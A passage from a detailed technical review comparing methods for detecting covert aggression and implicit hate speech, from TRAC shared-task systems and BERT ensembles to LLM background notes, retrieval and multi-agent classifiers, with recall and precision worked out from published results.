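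Sarcasm that depends on the situation should survive translation better. The remark about how much fun it is to watch sports with a woman in the room would still be sexist after a literal translation into French and back into English. But the copies would not give the classifier the knowledge it lacks. For example, none of the four versions of the question about the student's PhD would identify the student.

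Neither team reported checking how many English copies kept their labels. Risch and Krestel could not use back-translated copies for Hindi because the translation into English often lost the meaning. Their Hindi system still found 82% of the covert Facebook comments, so high covert recall was possible without back-translation, at least where the classifier applied the covert label often.

Back-translation also multiplies labelling errors, because every copy keeps the original post's label. One training post labelled covert consists only of the hashtag "#THANKY0UTAKER", apparently wrestling fans' farewell to The Undertaker, so its label may be wrong.

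### Pseudo-labelling

Pseudo-labelling uses a trained classifier to label new posts, then adds them to the training data as if people had labelled them. Aroyehun and Gelbukh took 22,075 tweets from a public hate-speech collection, labelled them with their best model and retrained the networks. On the development data, five of the seven networks improved and two got slightly worse, for an average gain of 0.02.

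They added the tweets partly to prepare for the surprise test set, which came from another platform. Their CNN-LSTM, trained with pseudo-labels and a sentiment score, had a weighted F1 of 0.592 on the Twitter test set, compared with 0.540 for the LSTM trained without either. On the Facebook test set it did worse than the LSTM, with 0.606 against 0.643. The two models differ in design as well as data, so pseudo-labelling may not have caused either difference.

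The CNN-LSTM found only 25% of the covert tweets. With pseudo-labelling, a classifier that misses covert attacks will label many of them non-aggressive and then train on those wrong labels. The network can still learn the vocabulary and style of Twitter this way, which may help more with overt aggression. Aroyehun and Gelbukh published no Twitter confusion matrix for the LSTM, so it is unclear whether covert recall rose or fell.

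### A capsule network on the enlarged data

*Hater-O-Genius Aggression Classification using Capsule Networks* combined Risch and Krestel's back-translated comments with a different kind of network. An ordinary CNN usually ends in max-pooling, which keeps the strongest response to each pattern and discards its position. A capsule network replaces this step with capsules, groups of artificial neurons whose joint output is a vector. The vector's length indicates how strongly a feature is present and its direction describes the feature. A "squashing" function keeps the length below 1:

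v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) × (s / ‖s‖)

Here s is the capsule's total input and ‖s‖ is its length. In a procedure called dynamic routing, each lower capsule sends more of its output to the higher capsules that agree with it. The network is meant to preserve the arrangement of the words and ignore unimportant ones.

The best capsule model had a weighted F1 of 0.652 on English Facebook, compared with 0.572 and 0.603 for two networks with max-pooling. Its lead over Aroyehun and Gelbukh's 0.643 amounts to roughly nine of the 916 test comments, so it could easily be due to chance. All the models trained on the enlarged data, so the experiment does not show what back-translation contributed.

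The covert class was still the hardest. The model missed a comment asking where the reader was when "your friends" killed hundreds of people in Bombay, and another asking whether people will soon have to give up cars for bullock carts. It also missed "Chit fund operators n loan sharks r more honest", an insult that leaves its target unnamed. (Chit funds are Indian savings schemes, some of them notorious for fraud.)

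Preparing the text may have made these comments harder to recognise. The researchers removed special characters and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "where"). Lists of stop words usually include "more", so the network may have received little except "chit fund operators loan sharks honest", which contains no comparison and hardly any insult. Aroyehun and Gelbukh also removed punctuation, including question marks, which were a useful cue for covert aggression in Hindi.

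### BERT on the 2018 comments

The most direct test of pre-training is to run a pre-trained model on the old test sets. In *Aggression Identification in Social Media*, Ramiandrisoa and Mothe (2020) trained BERT-large (340 million parameters) on the 2018 English data. The model would have come third on both test sets, with a weighted F1 of 0.627 on Facebook and 0.595 on Twitter.

| Test set | OAG F1 | CAG F1 | NAG F1 |
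|---|---|---|---|
| English Facebook | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| English Twitter | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

BERT's covert F1 is no better than that of Risch and Krestel's older system, which scored 0.36 on Facebook and 0.41 on Twitter. Ramiandrisoa and Mothe don't state BERT's covert recall, but it can be estimated for Facebook, where BERT labelled 181 harmless comments covert and 74 overt. Together with the F1 scores, these counts imply that BERT found between 49% and 60% of the covert comments, with a precision of about 27%. This recall and precision are close to those of the 2018 systems.

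BERT may still have been modestly better than Risch and Krestel's system at detecting aggression of either kind. Judging from the figures, BERT missed between 44 and 58 of the 286 aggressive comments, while their system missed 49. BERT labelled 255 harmless comments aggressive and their system 284, so BERT probably missed about as many aggressive comments with fewer false alarms.

However, this was one training run of one model. In later experiments, Risch and Krestel found that the F1 of otherwise identical BERT models varied by up to five percentage points because of chance factors such as the random starting weights. Ramiandrisoa and Mothe also removed punctuation, so BERT could not use question marks either.

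### The 2020 competition

By 2020, many teams were using BERT or similar models. The table gives the weighted F1 scores that Kumar and colleagues reported for all 16 teams in the English aggression task, along with their Hindi and Bangla scores if they entered those tasks too. The papers of three of these teams come up below: Mishra, Prasad and Mishra (2020), *Multilingual Joint Fine-tuning of Transformer models for identifying Trolling, Aggression and Cyberbullying*; Baruah, Das and colleagues (2020), *Aggression Identification in English, Hindi and Bangla Text*; and Ramiandrisoa and Mothe (2020), *IRIT at TRAC 2020*.

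| Approach | English | Hindi | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of BERT models (Risch and Krestel) | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.821 |
| Transformers trained on combined tasks or languages (Mishra and colleagues) | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.780 |
| One BERT-based system for all tasks | 0.756 | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Not described | 0.739 | – | – |
| BERT for English, word counts for Hindi and Bangla (Baruah and colleagues) | 0.728 | 0.794 | 0.808 |
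| BiLSTM | 0.724 | – | – |
| BERT trained on aggression and misogyny together | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.736 |
| Not described | 0.714 | 0.700 | 0.685 |
| LSTM with word vectors adjusted to a lexicon of abuse | 0.677 | 0.726 | 0.745 |
| Several classifiers using BERT vectors | 0.663 | – | – |
| CNN and LSTM | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.717 |
| BERT with added 2018 data (Ramiandrisoa and Mothe) | 0.635 | – | – |
| Linguistic rules and features of style | 0.629 | – | – |
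| Sentence vectors and decision trees | 0.607 | – | – |
| Not described | 0.441 | – | – |
| Word counts and sentiment | 0.430 | 0.594 | 0.448 |

The English entries that used BERT ranged from first place to twelfth, so pre-training alone did not ensure a good result. A high rank did not ensure good detection of aggression either. Mishra and colleagues, who came second in English, had a weighted F1 of 0.795 on the development data but a macro F1 of only 0.596. Given the class sizes, these scores imply an F1 of about 0.89 for the non-aggressive class and an average of about 0.45 for the two aggressive classes. The macro F1 on the training data was 0.90, so much of what the model learned about those comments did not carry over to new ones.

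Their method combined each aggression label with a misogyny label, such as "covert and gendered" or "covert and not gendered". They then added the probabilities of the two covert combinations to get the probability of covert aggression. This can identify a covert comment that would be missed by choosing the most likely combination. For example, if the model gives "non-aggressive and not gendered" 40%, "covert and gendered" 30% and "covert and not gendered" 25%, the most likely combination is non-aggressive, but covert totals 55%. In practice, adding the probabilities hardly changed the scores.

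Covert recall can be compared across three of the papers because they used the same 1,200 English comments. Baruah and colleagues published matrices for BERT, RoBERTa (a similar transformer) and a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that here used counts of words and character sequences. Each cell lists overt, covert and non-aggressive predictions.

| System | OAG (286) | CAG (224) | NAG (690) |
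|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Baruah and colleagues | 131 / 26 / 129 | 3 / 86 / 135 | 10 / 3 / 677 |
| RoBERTa, Baruah and colleagues | 159 / 38 / 89 | 28 / 64 / 132 | 19 / 26 / 645 |
| BERT, Baruah and colleagues | 136 / 97 / 53 | 19 / 122 / 83 | 18 / 48 / 624 |
| BERT, Ramiandrisoa and Mothe | 197 / 3 / 86 | 67 / 6 / 151 | 38 / 19 / 633 |
| BERT ensemble, Risch and Krestel (approximate) | 189 / 80 / 20 | 29 / 159 / 36 | 28 / 55 / 614 |

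Risch and Krestel give only rounded percentages, so the last row is an estimate and does not add up exactly. The next table compares the five systems on the covert class.

| System | Weighted F1 | Covert recall | Covert precision | Covert, missed | Harmless, labelled covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.717 | 38% | 75% | 60% | 0.4% |
| RoBERTa | 0.699 | 29% | 50% | 59% | 4% |
| BERT, Baruah and colleagues | 0.729 | 54% | 46% | 37% | 7% |
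| BERT, Ramiandrisoa and Mothe | 0.635 | 3% | 21% | 67% | 3% |
| BERT ensemble | 0.803 | 71% | 54% | 16% | 8% |

The word-count SVM found more covert comments than RoBERTa, and three quarters of its covert labels were correct. Baruah and colleagues' BERT found even more, but with lower precision. The ensemble had higher recall and precision than that BERT model. It found about 37 more covert comments and labelled only about seven more harmless comments covert, so its higher recall did not come only from applying the label more often.

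The Hindi and Bangla results are less favourable to pre-trained models. The covert counts below are the row totals of Baruah and colleagues' matrices. They match Risch and Krestel's counts but differ from the 215 and 169 in the organisers' overview.

| System | Hindi (191): recall | Hindi: precision | Bangla (225): recall | Bangla: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 63% | 53% | 52% | 79% |
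| XLM-RoBERTa | 53% | 50% | 51% | 61% |
| Multilingual BERT | no valid result | – | 44% | 56% |
| BERT ensemble | 72% | 49% | 62% | 63% |

The SVM matched or outperformed both single transformers, perhaps because the transformers' training data covered about a hundred languages and included relatively little Hindi and Bangla. The ensemble had the highest covert recall in both languages but lower precision than the SVM, so its higher recall may come partly from using the covert label more often. The ensemble's covert F1 was about 0.58 in Hindi and 0.63 in Bangla, again the lowest of its three classes.

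### When more covert examples did not help

Ramiandrisoa and Mothe's competition entry is the clearest failure. They added 2,922 covert and 2,940 overt comments from 2018 to the 2020 English training data, which balanced the classes at 3,375 comments each. The weighted F1 rose from 0.618 to 0.635, but the model found only six of the 224 covert test comments.

A likely explanation is that the model learned to recognise where the comments came from. Nearly 87% of its covert examples were Facebook comments from 2018, while all its harmless examples were YouTube comments from the 2020 data, so it could separate most covert examples from harmless ones by topic or style. In the test set, where everything came from the 2020 collection, covert comments would look like the harmless examples. Overt comments would too, but the model could still recognise them by their insults, and it found 69% of them.

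Adding all the aggressive comments from 2018, for a total of 6,305 covert examples, lowered the weighted F1 to 0.589. A fairer test would also add harmless comments from 2018, so that the source no longer predicted the label.

### What made the ensemble better?

Risch and Krestel trained 20 BERT models for English and added up their probabilities. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that model i gives to class j, the ensemble chooses the class with the largest sum:

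p₁ⱼ + p₂ⱼ + … + p₂₀ⱼ

Summing the models' probabilities allows one confident prediction to outweigh two uncertain ones. Suppose three models give a comment probabilities of 52%, 51% and 20% for non-aggressive and 45%, 46% and 75% for covert. A majority vote would label the comment non-aggressive, but the sums are 1.23 for non-aggressive and 1.66 for covert, so the ensemble labels it covert.

On the development data, F1 rose until the ensemble had 10 to 15 models and then levelled off. The average single model was about four percentage points worse than the best ensemble according to the paper's description of the experiment, but about two according to its conclusion. Most of the gain came from giving the models different random starting weights, and less came from training them on slightly different data.

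Averaging removes errors that differ from model to model, but not errors that all 20 models share, such as failing to identify whom a comment alludes to. It may still help with covert aggression, because models' predictions differ more on that class. In Risch and Krestel's 2018 system, the neural network's predictions correlated with the word-based model's at 0.81 for non-aggressive comments, 0.73 for overtly aggressive ones and 0.62 for covertly aggressive ones.

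The English system also used a class-weighted loss. The loss is the quantity that training tries to minimise. For a comment whose true class is c, it is normally −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to that class. Class weighting multiplies it by a weight that is larger for rare classes, commonly

w = N / (3n)

where N is the number of training comments and n is the number in class c. Risch and Krestel say only that they weighted by the class distribution. With this common formula, the weights would be 0.42 for non-aggressive, 3.14 for covert and 3.27 for overt comments. An error on a covert comment would cost the model about seven times as much as the same error on a harmless one.

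For an ideal model, weighting has the same effect as multiplying each class's true probability by its weight. Suppose a comment has a 12% chance of being covert, 5% of being overt and 83% of being harmless. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.38, 0.16 and 0.35, so the model would label it covert. Weighting therefore makes the classifier more likely to assign rare labels, but gives it no new information about sarcasm. The effect may be weaker in a large network that already fits its training data closely.

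Risch and Krestel did not report results for an unweighted version of their English system. Their Hindi system used no class weights and still found 72% of the covert comments, so weighting was not essential there. However, covert comments made up 21% of the Hindi training data and only 11% of the English.

Input length is another possible reason. Baruah and colleagues cut comments off after 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for BERT, and Ramiandrisoa and Mothe after 40, while Risch and Krestel's English system took up to 220. About 23% of the English test comments had at least 50 words, compared with 7% in the training data, so the shorter limits would have removed the end of many test comments, sometimes including the attack. But length cannot explain everything. For RoBERTa, Baruah and colleagues split long comments into parts instead of cutting them, and it still found fewer covert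 comments than their BERT.

The ensemble's BERT models also lost information by replacing every emoji with the same "unknown" symbol. The most frequent emoji alone occurs 488 times in the English training data. Risch and Krestel expect that replacing emojis with descriptions, such as "face with tears of joy", would improve the results. The descriptions might help with sarcasm in particular if writers use laughing faces to mock people.

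### Why 0.80 in 2020 is not an improvement on 0.64 in 2018

The winning weighted F1 in English rose from 0.64 on Facebook comments in 2018 to 0.80 in 2020, but the two test sets differ in platform, subjects and class mix.

Two results suggest that the 2020 test was easier. Baruah and colleagues' SVM, a type of classifier already common in 2018, scored 0.717 in 2020, higher than any 2018 entry on English Facebook. Nearly half of the apparent progress therefore occurred without a pre-trained model. BERT-large, which is pre-trained, scored only 0.627 on the 2018 Facebook test set, below that year's winner. Measuring progress would require running the 2020 ensemble on the 2018 comments and reporting each class separately.

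Research on online aggression does not always focus on covert attacks. In *A Survey on Online Aggression*, Mane, Kundu and Sharma (2023) include covert attacks in their definition of cyber-aggression but say the detection methods they review are for explicitly aggressive content. In the abstracts collected in *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Trolling, Aggression and Cyberbullying* (Kumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2020), the TRAC 2020 teams summarise their results mainly by overall scores and ranks.

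### The price of higher recall

Lowering the probability threshold for the covert label can raise a classifier's covert recall without retraining. In the three-class illustration, moving the cut-offs from 0.5 to 1 on each side raises covert recall from 38% to 68% but lowers recall for the other two classes.

The cost depends on how many posts each class has. With the class sizes of the 2018 English Facebook test set, the illustration gives these results:

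| Cut-offs | Covert comments found (of 142) | Harmless comments labelled covert (of 630) | Overt comments labelled covert (of 144) | Covert precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 54 | 152 | 35 | 23% |
| −1 and 1 | 97 | 301 | 69 | 21% |

Widening the cut-offs catches 43 more covert comments but also mislabels 149 more harmless ones as covert. Precision hardly changes because correct and false covert labels both roughly double.

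Two real systems show a similar trade-off. On the same test set, Risch and Krestel's 2018 system labeled 122 more comments as covert than Aroyehun and Gelbukh's did. Only 25 of the additional labels, or about 20%, were correct, while 77 went to harmless comments and 20 to overtly aggressive ones.

The systems differed in their networks, features, text preparation and back-translated data, so the comparison does not show what would happen if one team changed only its cut-off. A proper test would vary the cut-off of a single classifier and report covert recall and precision at each setting.

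Precision would be much lower in an ordinary comment section if a larger share of the comments there were harmless. Suppose 10,000 comments include 100 covert and 100 overt ones, and the rest are harmless. Aroyehun and Gelbukh's system labelled 23% of the harmless Facebook comments covert. At the same error rates, it would find 45 covert comments and wrongly label about 2,200 harmless ones covert, for a precision of 2%. To reach 50% precision with the same covert recall, it could mislabel only about 26 of the 9,800 harmless comments.

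## Do conversational context and large language models help?

Conversational context and large language models (LLMs) can both help a classifier recognise implicit hate speech, but the results range from a large gain in recall to a large loss. Published tests on covert aggression itself are hard to find, if there are any. LLMs are transformers trained on very large amounts of text that can follow written instructions, called prompts. The LLMs tested in these experiments are older and weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may score higher.

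The experiments use two approaches. The first adds information that a single message lacks, such as the preceding comments, the headline it responds to or facts about the people it mentions. The second has a model state what the message implies before it is classified. For the question about the student's PhD, the implication might be "this student is living off taxpayers". The approaches overlap because an LLM that explains a message also draws on facts it learned in training.

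### What Latent Hatred can show about covert aggression

Several of the tests use Latent Hatred (ElSherief et al., 2021), the dataset that the earlier question about Chicago came from. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) describes it as 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups. About 62% are not hateful, 33% are implicitly hateful and 5% explicitly so. The implicit tweets fall into six main types: white grievance (24%), incitement (20%), stereotyping (18%), claims of inferiority (14%), irony (13%) and threats (10%).

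The results apply only partly to covert aggression. Irony, stereotypes and veiled threats occur in both hateful tweets and covert aggression, and most experiments test only whether a classifier recognizes a tweet as hateful, which is similar to testing whether it misses a covert attack. But level errors can't occur in such a test, and the dataset leaves out attacks on politicians and parties. It contains tweets without the surrounding conversation, and even its harmless tweets come from accounts that talk about race a lot.

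Some labels are doubtful here too. Brook and Markov found a tweet, apparently a link to a news report, saying that more and more Israeli Jews are moving to Berlin. The annotators had labelled it as a hateful stereotype.

### Adding the conversation

Adding context from the conversation has had mixed results. Brook and Markov summarise several earlier studies:

- Gao and Huang (2017) gave a classifier usernames and article titles along with comments on news articles, and its F1 for hate speech rose by five points.
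- Markov and Daelemans (2022) added earlier replies to Facebook comments about migrants. F1 for identifying the target of the hate rose by six points.
- Pérez and colleagues (2023) added article titles and earlier comments. F1 rose by two points for separating hateful from harmless comments, and by six for more detailed categories.
- Menini and colleagues (2021) showed annotators the conversation around posts from the Founta dataset. The share they labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. A classifier that received the same context did worse than one without it.

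The last study shows that context can change a post's correct label as well as the classifier's prediction. Some posts that look abusive alone may be banter or a quotation. Covert aggression can instead look harmless alone, as in the ComMA comment that looks like a compliment until one reads the hostile comment it endorses. Someone who labels such comments without the thread will get some of them wrong, and a classifier that uses the thread correctly would then be marked wrong on those comments.

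In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding only the news headline helps a model detect misogyny in comments. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, with 1,120 implicitly misogynistic Italian Facebook comments on news about women. With an English prompt, the headline raised the share of comments it detected from 77% to 89%. With an Italian prompt, the share rose from 84% to 87%.

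This improved recall, but the effect on false positives is unknown because the test included no harmless comments. A headline about the murder of a woman may also make the model more likely to flag every comment below it. Testing this would require harmless comments under the same headlines.

### Background notes written by a language model

When the conversation is missing, a system can still add general knowledge. In October 2025, Brook and Markov had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, write a short note about each tweet in Latent Hatred. They prompted it for factual background on obscure names and events, and for any implicit meaning or sarcasm, without mentioning hate speech. A separate program then turned each tweet and its note into vectors, which a small neural network classified.

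The table shows the average of ten runs for the main variants.

| Input to the classifier | Macro F1 | F1 for hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Tweet with Wikipedia descriptions of the names in it | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Tweet with vectors from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Tweet and Gemini's note, joined into one text | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Tweet and Gemini's note, as separate vectors | 0.75 | 0.69 |
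| No classifier: Gemini answers "yes" or "no" | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Gemini's notes raised macro F1 by three points, but ConceptNet raised it by two without a language model. The notes worked best when they were encoded in a separate vector from the tweet. They averaged 78 tokens and the tweets only 17, so a note could easily outweigh the tweet when the two were joined. Two methods that blended them more deeply did slightly worse than using the tweet alone.

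The Wikipedia variant uses a simple lookup, which can retrieve text on the wrong subject. For a tweet about Donald Trump's applications for foreign workers' visas, it retrieved a description of trump cards. Gemini's note correctly explained the visa programme and why critics objected to Trump's use of it.

With separate vectors, average precision across the two classes rose from 0.73 to 0.75, and average recall rose from 0.72 to 0.75. Merely flagging more tweets would have raised recall for hateful tweets but lowered it for harmless ones, so it does not fully explain the improvement.

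The notes also caused new errors. The classifier with notes missed 158 hateful tweets that the classifier without them had caught, nearly 4% of the test set. Many were short and explicit, such as "yes kill all christians". Gemini's note on that tweet even included the fact that such calls are hate speech under many definitions, but its encyclopaedic account of Christianity may have obscured the threat. The classifier with notes also flagged 187 harmless tweets that the other had passed. In one, the writer warned people that becoming a "groyper", a member of an American far-right movement, would ruin their lives. The note described the movement's ideology, and the classifier apparently treated that ideology as the writer's own.

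In a second task, the classifier labeled the type of implicit hate. Adding the notes in separate vectors raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.61 for threats and from 0.56 to 0.58 for irony, but did not change it for stereotypes or white grievance. Gemini alone scored 0.24 on irony and 0.08 on incitement. It received only the names of the types, without definitions or examples, so the low scores may partly reflect confusion about the boundaries between types.

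### Looking up people, slang and theory

A language model may lack information about a recent event or a local celebrity. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by searching a collection of texts and adding relevant passages to the prompt. In October 2026, Crescenzi and colleagues tried three sources for detecting and explaining implicit misogyny: Wikipedia, slang entries from Wiktionary, and two academic books on misogyny and anti-feminism.

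The search for Wikipedia passages works roughly as follows:

1. A program finds names in the comment and the headline and looks up the matching pages.
2. It scores each sentence on a page: three points if it mentions the name, two if it contains a word such as "violence" or "sexism", and one if it is among the first three sentences. It keeps at most eight sentences.
3. It compares the vectors of the passages with that of the comment and discards those that are too dissimilar.
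4. It adds what remains to the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B decides whether the comment is misogynistic and states the assumption behind it.

Retrieval raised recall on the Italian comments but not on SBIC+, a set of 2,344 misogynistic English messages. The Italian results come from prompts written in Italian, and the version without retrieval already includes the headline.

| Added source | Recall, Italian | Italian comments with a match | Recall, English | English messages with a match |
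|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – | 97% | – |
| Wikipedia | 88% | 87% | 96% | 3% |
| Slang | 92% | 10% | 81% | 57% |
| Feminist books | 92% | 30% | 72% | 41% |

The slang result is suspicious because the program found slang entries for only about 109 of the 1,120 Italian comments, yet recall rose by the equivalent of 57 comments. Without retrieval, the model had missed about 13% of the comments, and at that rate it would have missed only about 15 of those 109. Unless its misses were concentrated there, or the recall figure for slang retrieval covers only comments with a match, the changed prompt probably contributed more to the gain than the definitions did.

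In English, the feminist books reduced recall by 24 points. Many of the English messages contain slurs or crude jokes that the model could detect without help, and an abstract passage about patriarchy may only have made them harder to detect. As in the headline test, precision is unknown.

Retrieval improved the explanations more. One Italian comment attacks Elena Cecchettin, who spoke publicly after her sister's murder, by calling silence dignified and ending with "the show must go on, right?" Without retrieval, the model explained the comment as meaning that women "are exploited to attract audiences and attention". With a Wikipedia passage about the case, it explained the comment as meaning that women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified, which is much closer to the insult.

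Two of the researchers compared explanations of 100 Italian and 100 English messages without knowing which system had written them. Leaving out ties and cases where they rejected every explanation, they preferred an explanation written with retrieval in 88 of 106 Italian judgments (83%) and 86 of 113 English ones (76%). These figures overstate retrieval's advantage, because each message had on average two or more explanations with retrieval and only one without. Choosing at random would have favoured retrieval about 70% of the time in Italian and 67% in English.

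Comparing single sources is fairer. In Italian, the two readers chose the explanation based on feminist books 41% of the time when one was available, compared with 22% for the explanation without retrieval. In English, the figures were 54% and 46%.

Some retrieved passages matched only a word in the comment. For a comment that made light of women's fear of male violence, the program retrieved the definition of an Italian slang term for exposing one's breasts, because the post under discussion mentioned clothing. The definition was accurate but did not help explain the comment.

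### Agents that represent the targeted groups

*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, January 2026) reports the largest gain over ordinary prompting. Its system uses agents, which are copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash with different roles and instructions. A "moderator" agent first labels a post "hate speech", "not hate speech" or "unsure". It can then consult a "community agent" for the group that the post is about, which the system builds from Wikipedia articles on the group's history and culture. The moderator makes the final decision.

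The researchers tested the system on ToxiGen, a collection of short machine-generated statements about minorities. Nearly all of its toxic examples are implicit. They sampled 100 human-labelled statements for each of six groups. The table gives averages over the groups. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step before answering.

| Method | Hateful statements found | Harmless statements flagged |
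|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42% | 2.3% |
| Prompt with examples | 51% | 3.5% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 59% | 4.5% |
| Moderator with community agents | 75% | 3.1% |

The gain here came mainly from recall, with no loss of precision. The agents found 16 percentage points more of the hateful statements than chain-of-thought prompting did and raised slightly fewer false alarms. If the same rates held for 10,000 comments of which 100 were hateful, the agents would find 75 of them and flag about 310 harmless ones, for a precision of about 20%. Chain-of-thought prompting would find 59 and flag about 450 harmless ones, for a precision of 12%.

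The improvement varied by group. Recall rose from 46% to 75% for hateful statements about Jewish people, but for those about Black people, the agents' recall was 80%, below the 82% for chain-of-thought prompting. The paper's claim that the agents had the highest recall for every group contradicts its own table.

The experiment meant to isolate the agents' contribution is hard to interpret. When the moderator could not consult them, its recall averaged only 35%, and it found none of the hateful statements about LGBTQ people. A plain prompt to the same model found 43% of those statements. A moderator that is allowed to answer "unsure" probably leaves difficult cases to the community agent, so without that agent it does worse than a model that has to decide alone. The comparison with ordinary prompts is therefore a better measure of what the system adds.

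This result provides only limited evidence about covert aggression. The system needs to know which group a post is about, but many covert attacks in the TRAC data concern a party or an unnamed "you". A "community agent" for a politician's supporters would also need current news more than history. The agents still missed some familiar forms of covert attack, such as the rhetorical question "Women already have the right to vote, so why are you fighting for it?", which the system classified as a factual remark.

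### Sending different messages to different tools

Background notes helped with some tweets and misled the classifier on others, so it may be better to add information only where it is needed. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, published such a system, called FAID, in August 2026. It sorts messages into three categories:

- Shallow: the intent is visible on the surface. A small BERT model classifies the message at once.
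- Targeted: the message contains a clue to a person, place, time or event. An LLM writes an explanation, and a BERT model classifies the message and the explanation together.
- Context-dependent: the meaning is unclear without more context. An LLM guesses the context with the help of a "playbook" of written rules and then gives a verdict.

The LLM was GPT-4 for English and DeepSeek-V3 for Chinese. Wang and colleagues developed the playbook with four agents and ten labelled examples. One agent classified an example, another diagnosed any mistakes, a third revised the rules, and a fourth rejected revisions that were too specific.

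One of their Chinese test messages translates as "As expected from a cotton picker, those movements are indeed proficient." It moves through the system as follows:

1. The router places the message in a template that defines the three categories and ends with a blank. BERT estimates which words fit the blank. Each category has its own list of words, and the one whose words have the highest average probability wins. Here it is the context-dependent category.
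2. DeepSeek-V3 receives the message and the playbook, which tells it to consider related events, the topic of discussion, the user's history and possible metaphors. With only the message to go on, it has to rely on the metaphor, and it connects picking cotton with slavery.
3. The playbook tells the model to treat this guess as the real context and check for contempt or mockery. The message need not name a group. In this context, the praise for skilful movements is a racist insult.
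4. The model returns its reasoning, the numbers of the rules it used and the verdict "hate", which is correct.

The same process produced an error on "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities." The annotators had labelled this as hateful, apparently as an allusion to concentration camps. The model generated a harmless scenario, treated it as fact and did not flag the message. A parent could write the same sentence to a child before a summer holiday, so its meaning cannot be determined from the words alone.

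The next table shows how accurately each tool handled each category in Latent Hatred. FAID's own choice is in bold.

| Category | BERT alone | LLM explanation plus BERT | LLM with playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | **64%** | 53% | 71% |
| Targeted | 60% | **81%** | 73% |
| Context-dependent | 60% | 64% | **68%** |

Explanations helped greatly with targeted messages but hurt with shallow ones, which supports treating the two differently. The playbook would have been more accurate than BERT for shallow messages, but Wang and colleagues chose BERT because it takes a few hundredths of a second rather than seconds. Better routing would add little, since overall accuracy on Latent Hatred was 70.1% when people assigned the categories and 69.6% when the automatic router did.

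FAID reached the 81% for targeted messages after adapting to the test set. For that category, it labels the test messages itself, keeps the labels on which several versions of the model agree, and trains on them before making its final predictions. It never uses the true labels, but a moderator's tool could adapt this way only by retraining regularly on new posts.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for hateful messages, but not recall or precision. The two scores still reveal something about the errors. If E is the share of all test messages that a system gets wrong, then

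share of all messages that are hateful and flagged = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

The share that is harmless and passed is the accuracy minus this number. For Latent Hatred, the results are:

| System | Accuracy | F1 | Hateful and flagged | Harmless and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with five examples | 64.5% | 0.66 | 35% | 30% |
| DuPL | 66.9% | 0.74 | 47% | 20% |
| FAID | 69.6% | 0.71 | 38% | 31% |

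FAID improved on GPT-4 mostly by finding more hateful messages, and it raised slightly fewer false alarms. DuPL, a rival system in which LLM agents debate possible hateful elements of a message, found the most hateful messages and had the highest F1, but it wrongly flagged many more harmless ones. A platform that mainly wants to avoid missing attacks might prefer DuPL, although it took 6.4 seconds per message on another English dataset, compared with 1.8 for FAID.

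### Gains without any added context

Better use of the labelled data may help as much as extra information. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) fine-tuned two small models on 14,273 tweets from Latent Hatred, without background notes. BERT reached a macro F1 of 0.74 and Meta's OPT-125M reached 0.76. Brook and Markov's best classifier, which used Gemini's notes, scored 0.75. The two studies split the data differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the notes did not improve the classifier beyond what fine-tuning alone can achieve.

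Cheremetiev, Kot and colleagues make a similar case in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025). They fine-tuned models that turn text into vectors, such as NV-Embed and E5, and report state-of-the-art results without adding context, emotion or sentiment data.

Proskurina and colleagues mainly study a simple classification method. They average the vectors of up to 500 hateful training posts to get a "prototype" of hate, do the same for harmless posts, and give a new post the label of the prototype its vector is more similar to. On Latent Hatred, this changed the fine-tuned models' F1 by less than half a point. It helped more when a model had been fine-tuned on another dataset. An OPT model fine-tuned on a different implicit-hate dataset had a macro F1 of about 0.52 on Latent Hatred's tweets, and using prototypes from Latent Hatred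 raised this to about 0.67.

They also tested two guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe text. They report only accuracy and macro F1, but these give approximate values for recall and the false-alarm rate if 35% of the test tweets are hateful, the same share as in their version of the dataset.

| Guard model and method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Hateful tweets found | Harmless tweets flagged |
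|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B, own verdict | 53% | 0.53 | about 70–80% | about 55–65% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B, prototypes | 64% | 0.62 | about 59% | about 33% |
| BLOOMZ-Guardrail-3B, own verdict | 66% | 0.49 | about 13% | about 6% |
| BLOOMZ-Guardrail-3B, prototypes | 63% | 0.61 | about 55% | about 32% |

Prototypes raised macro F1 by about ten points for both models. Llama Guard had flagged more than half of the harmless tweets, and with prototypes it raised fewer false alarms but missed more hateful tweets. The BLOOMZ model had missed almost all the hateful tweets, and with prototypes it caught more of them but also flagged more harmless ones.

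Irony and incitement remained difficult for models trained on other datasets. BERT consistently missed question-and-answer jokes and calls to action phrased in neutral or positive words, such as "White Alabama is counting on you."

### Missed metaphors and false alarms

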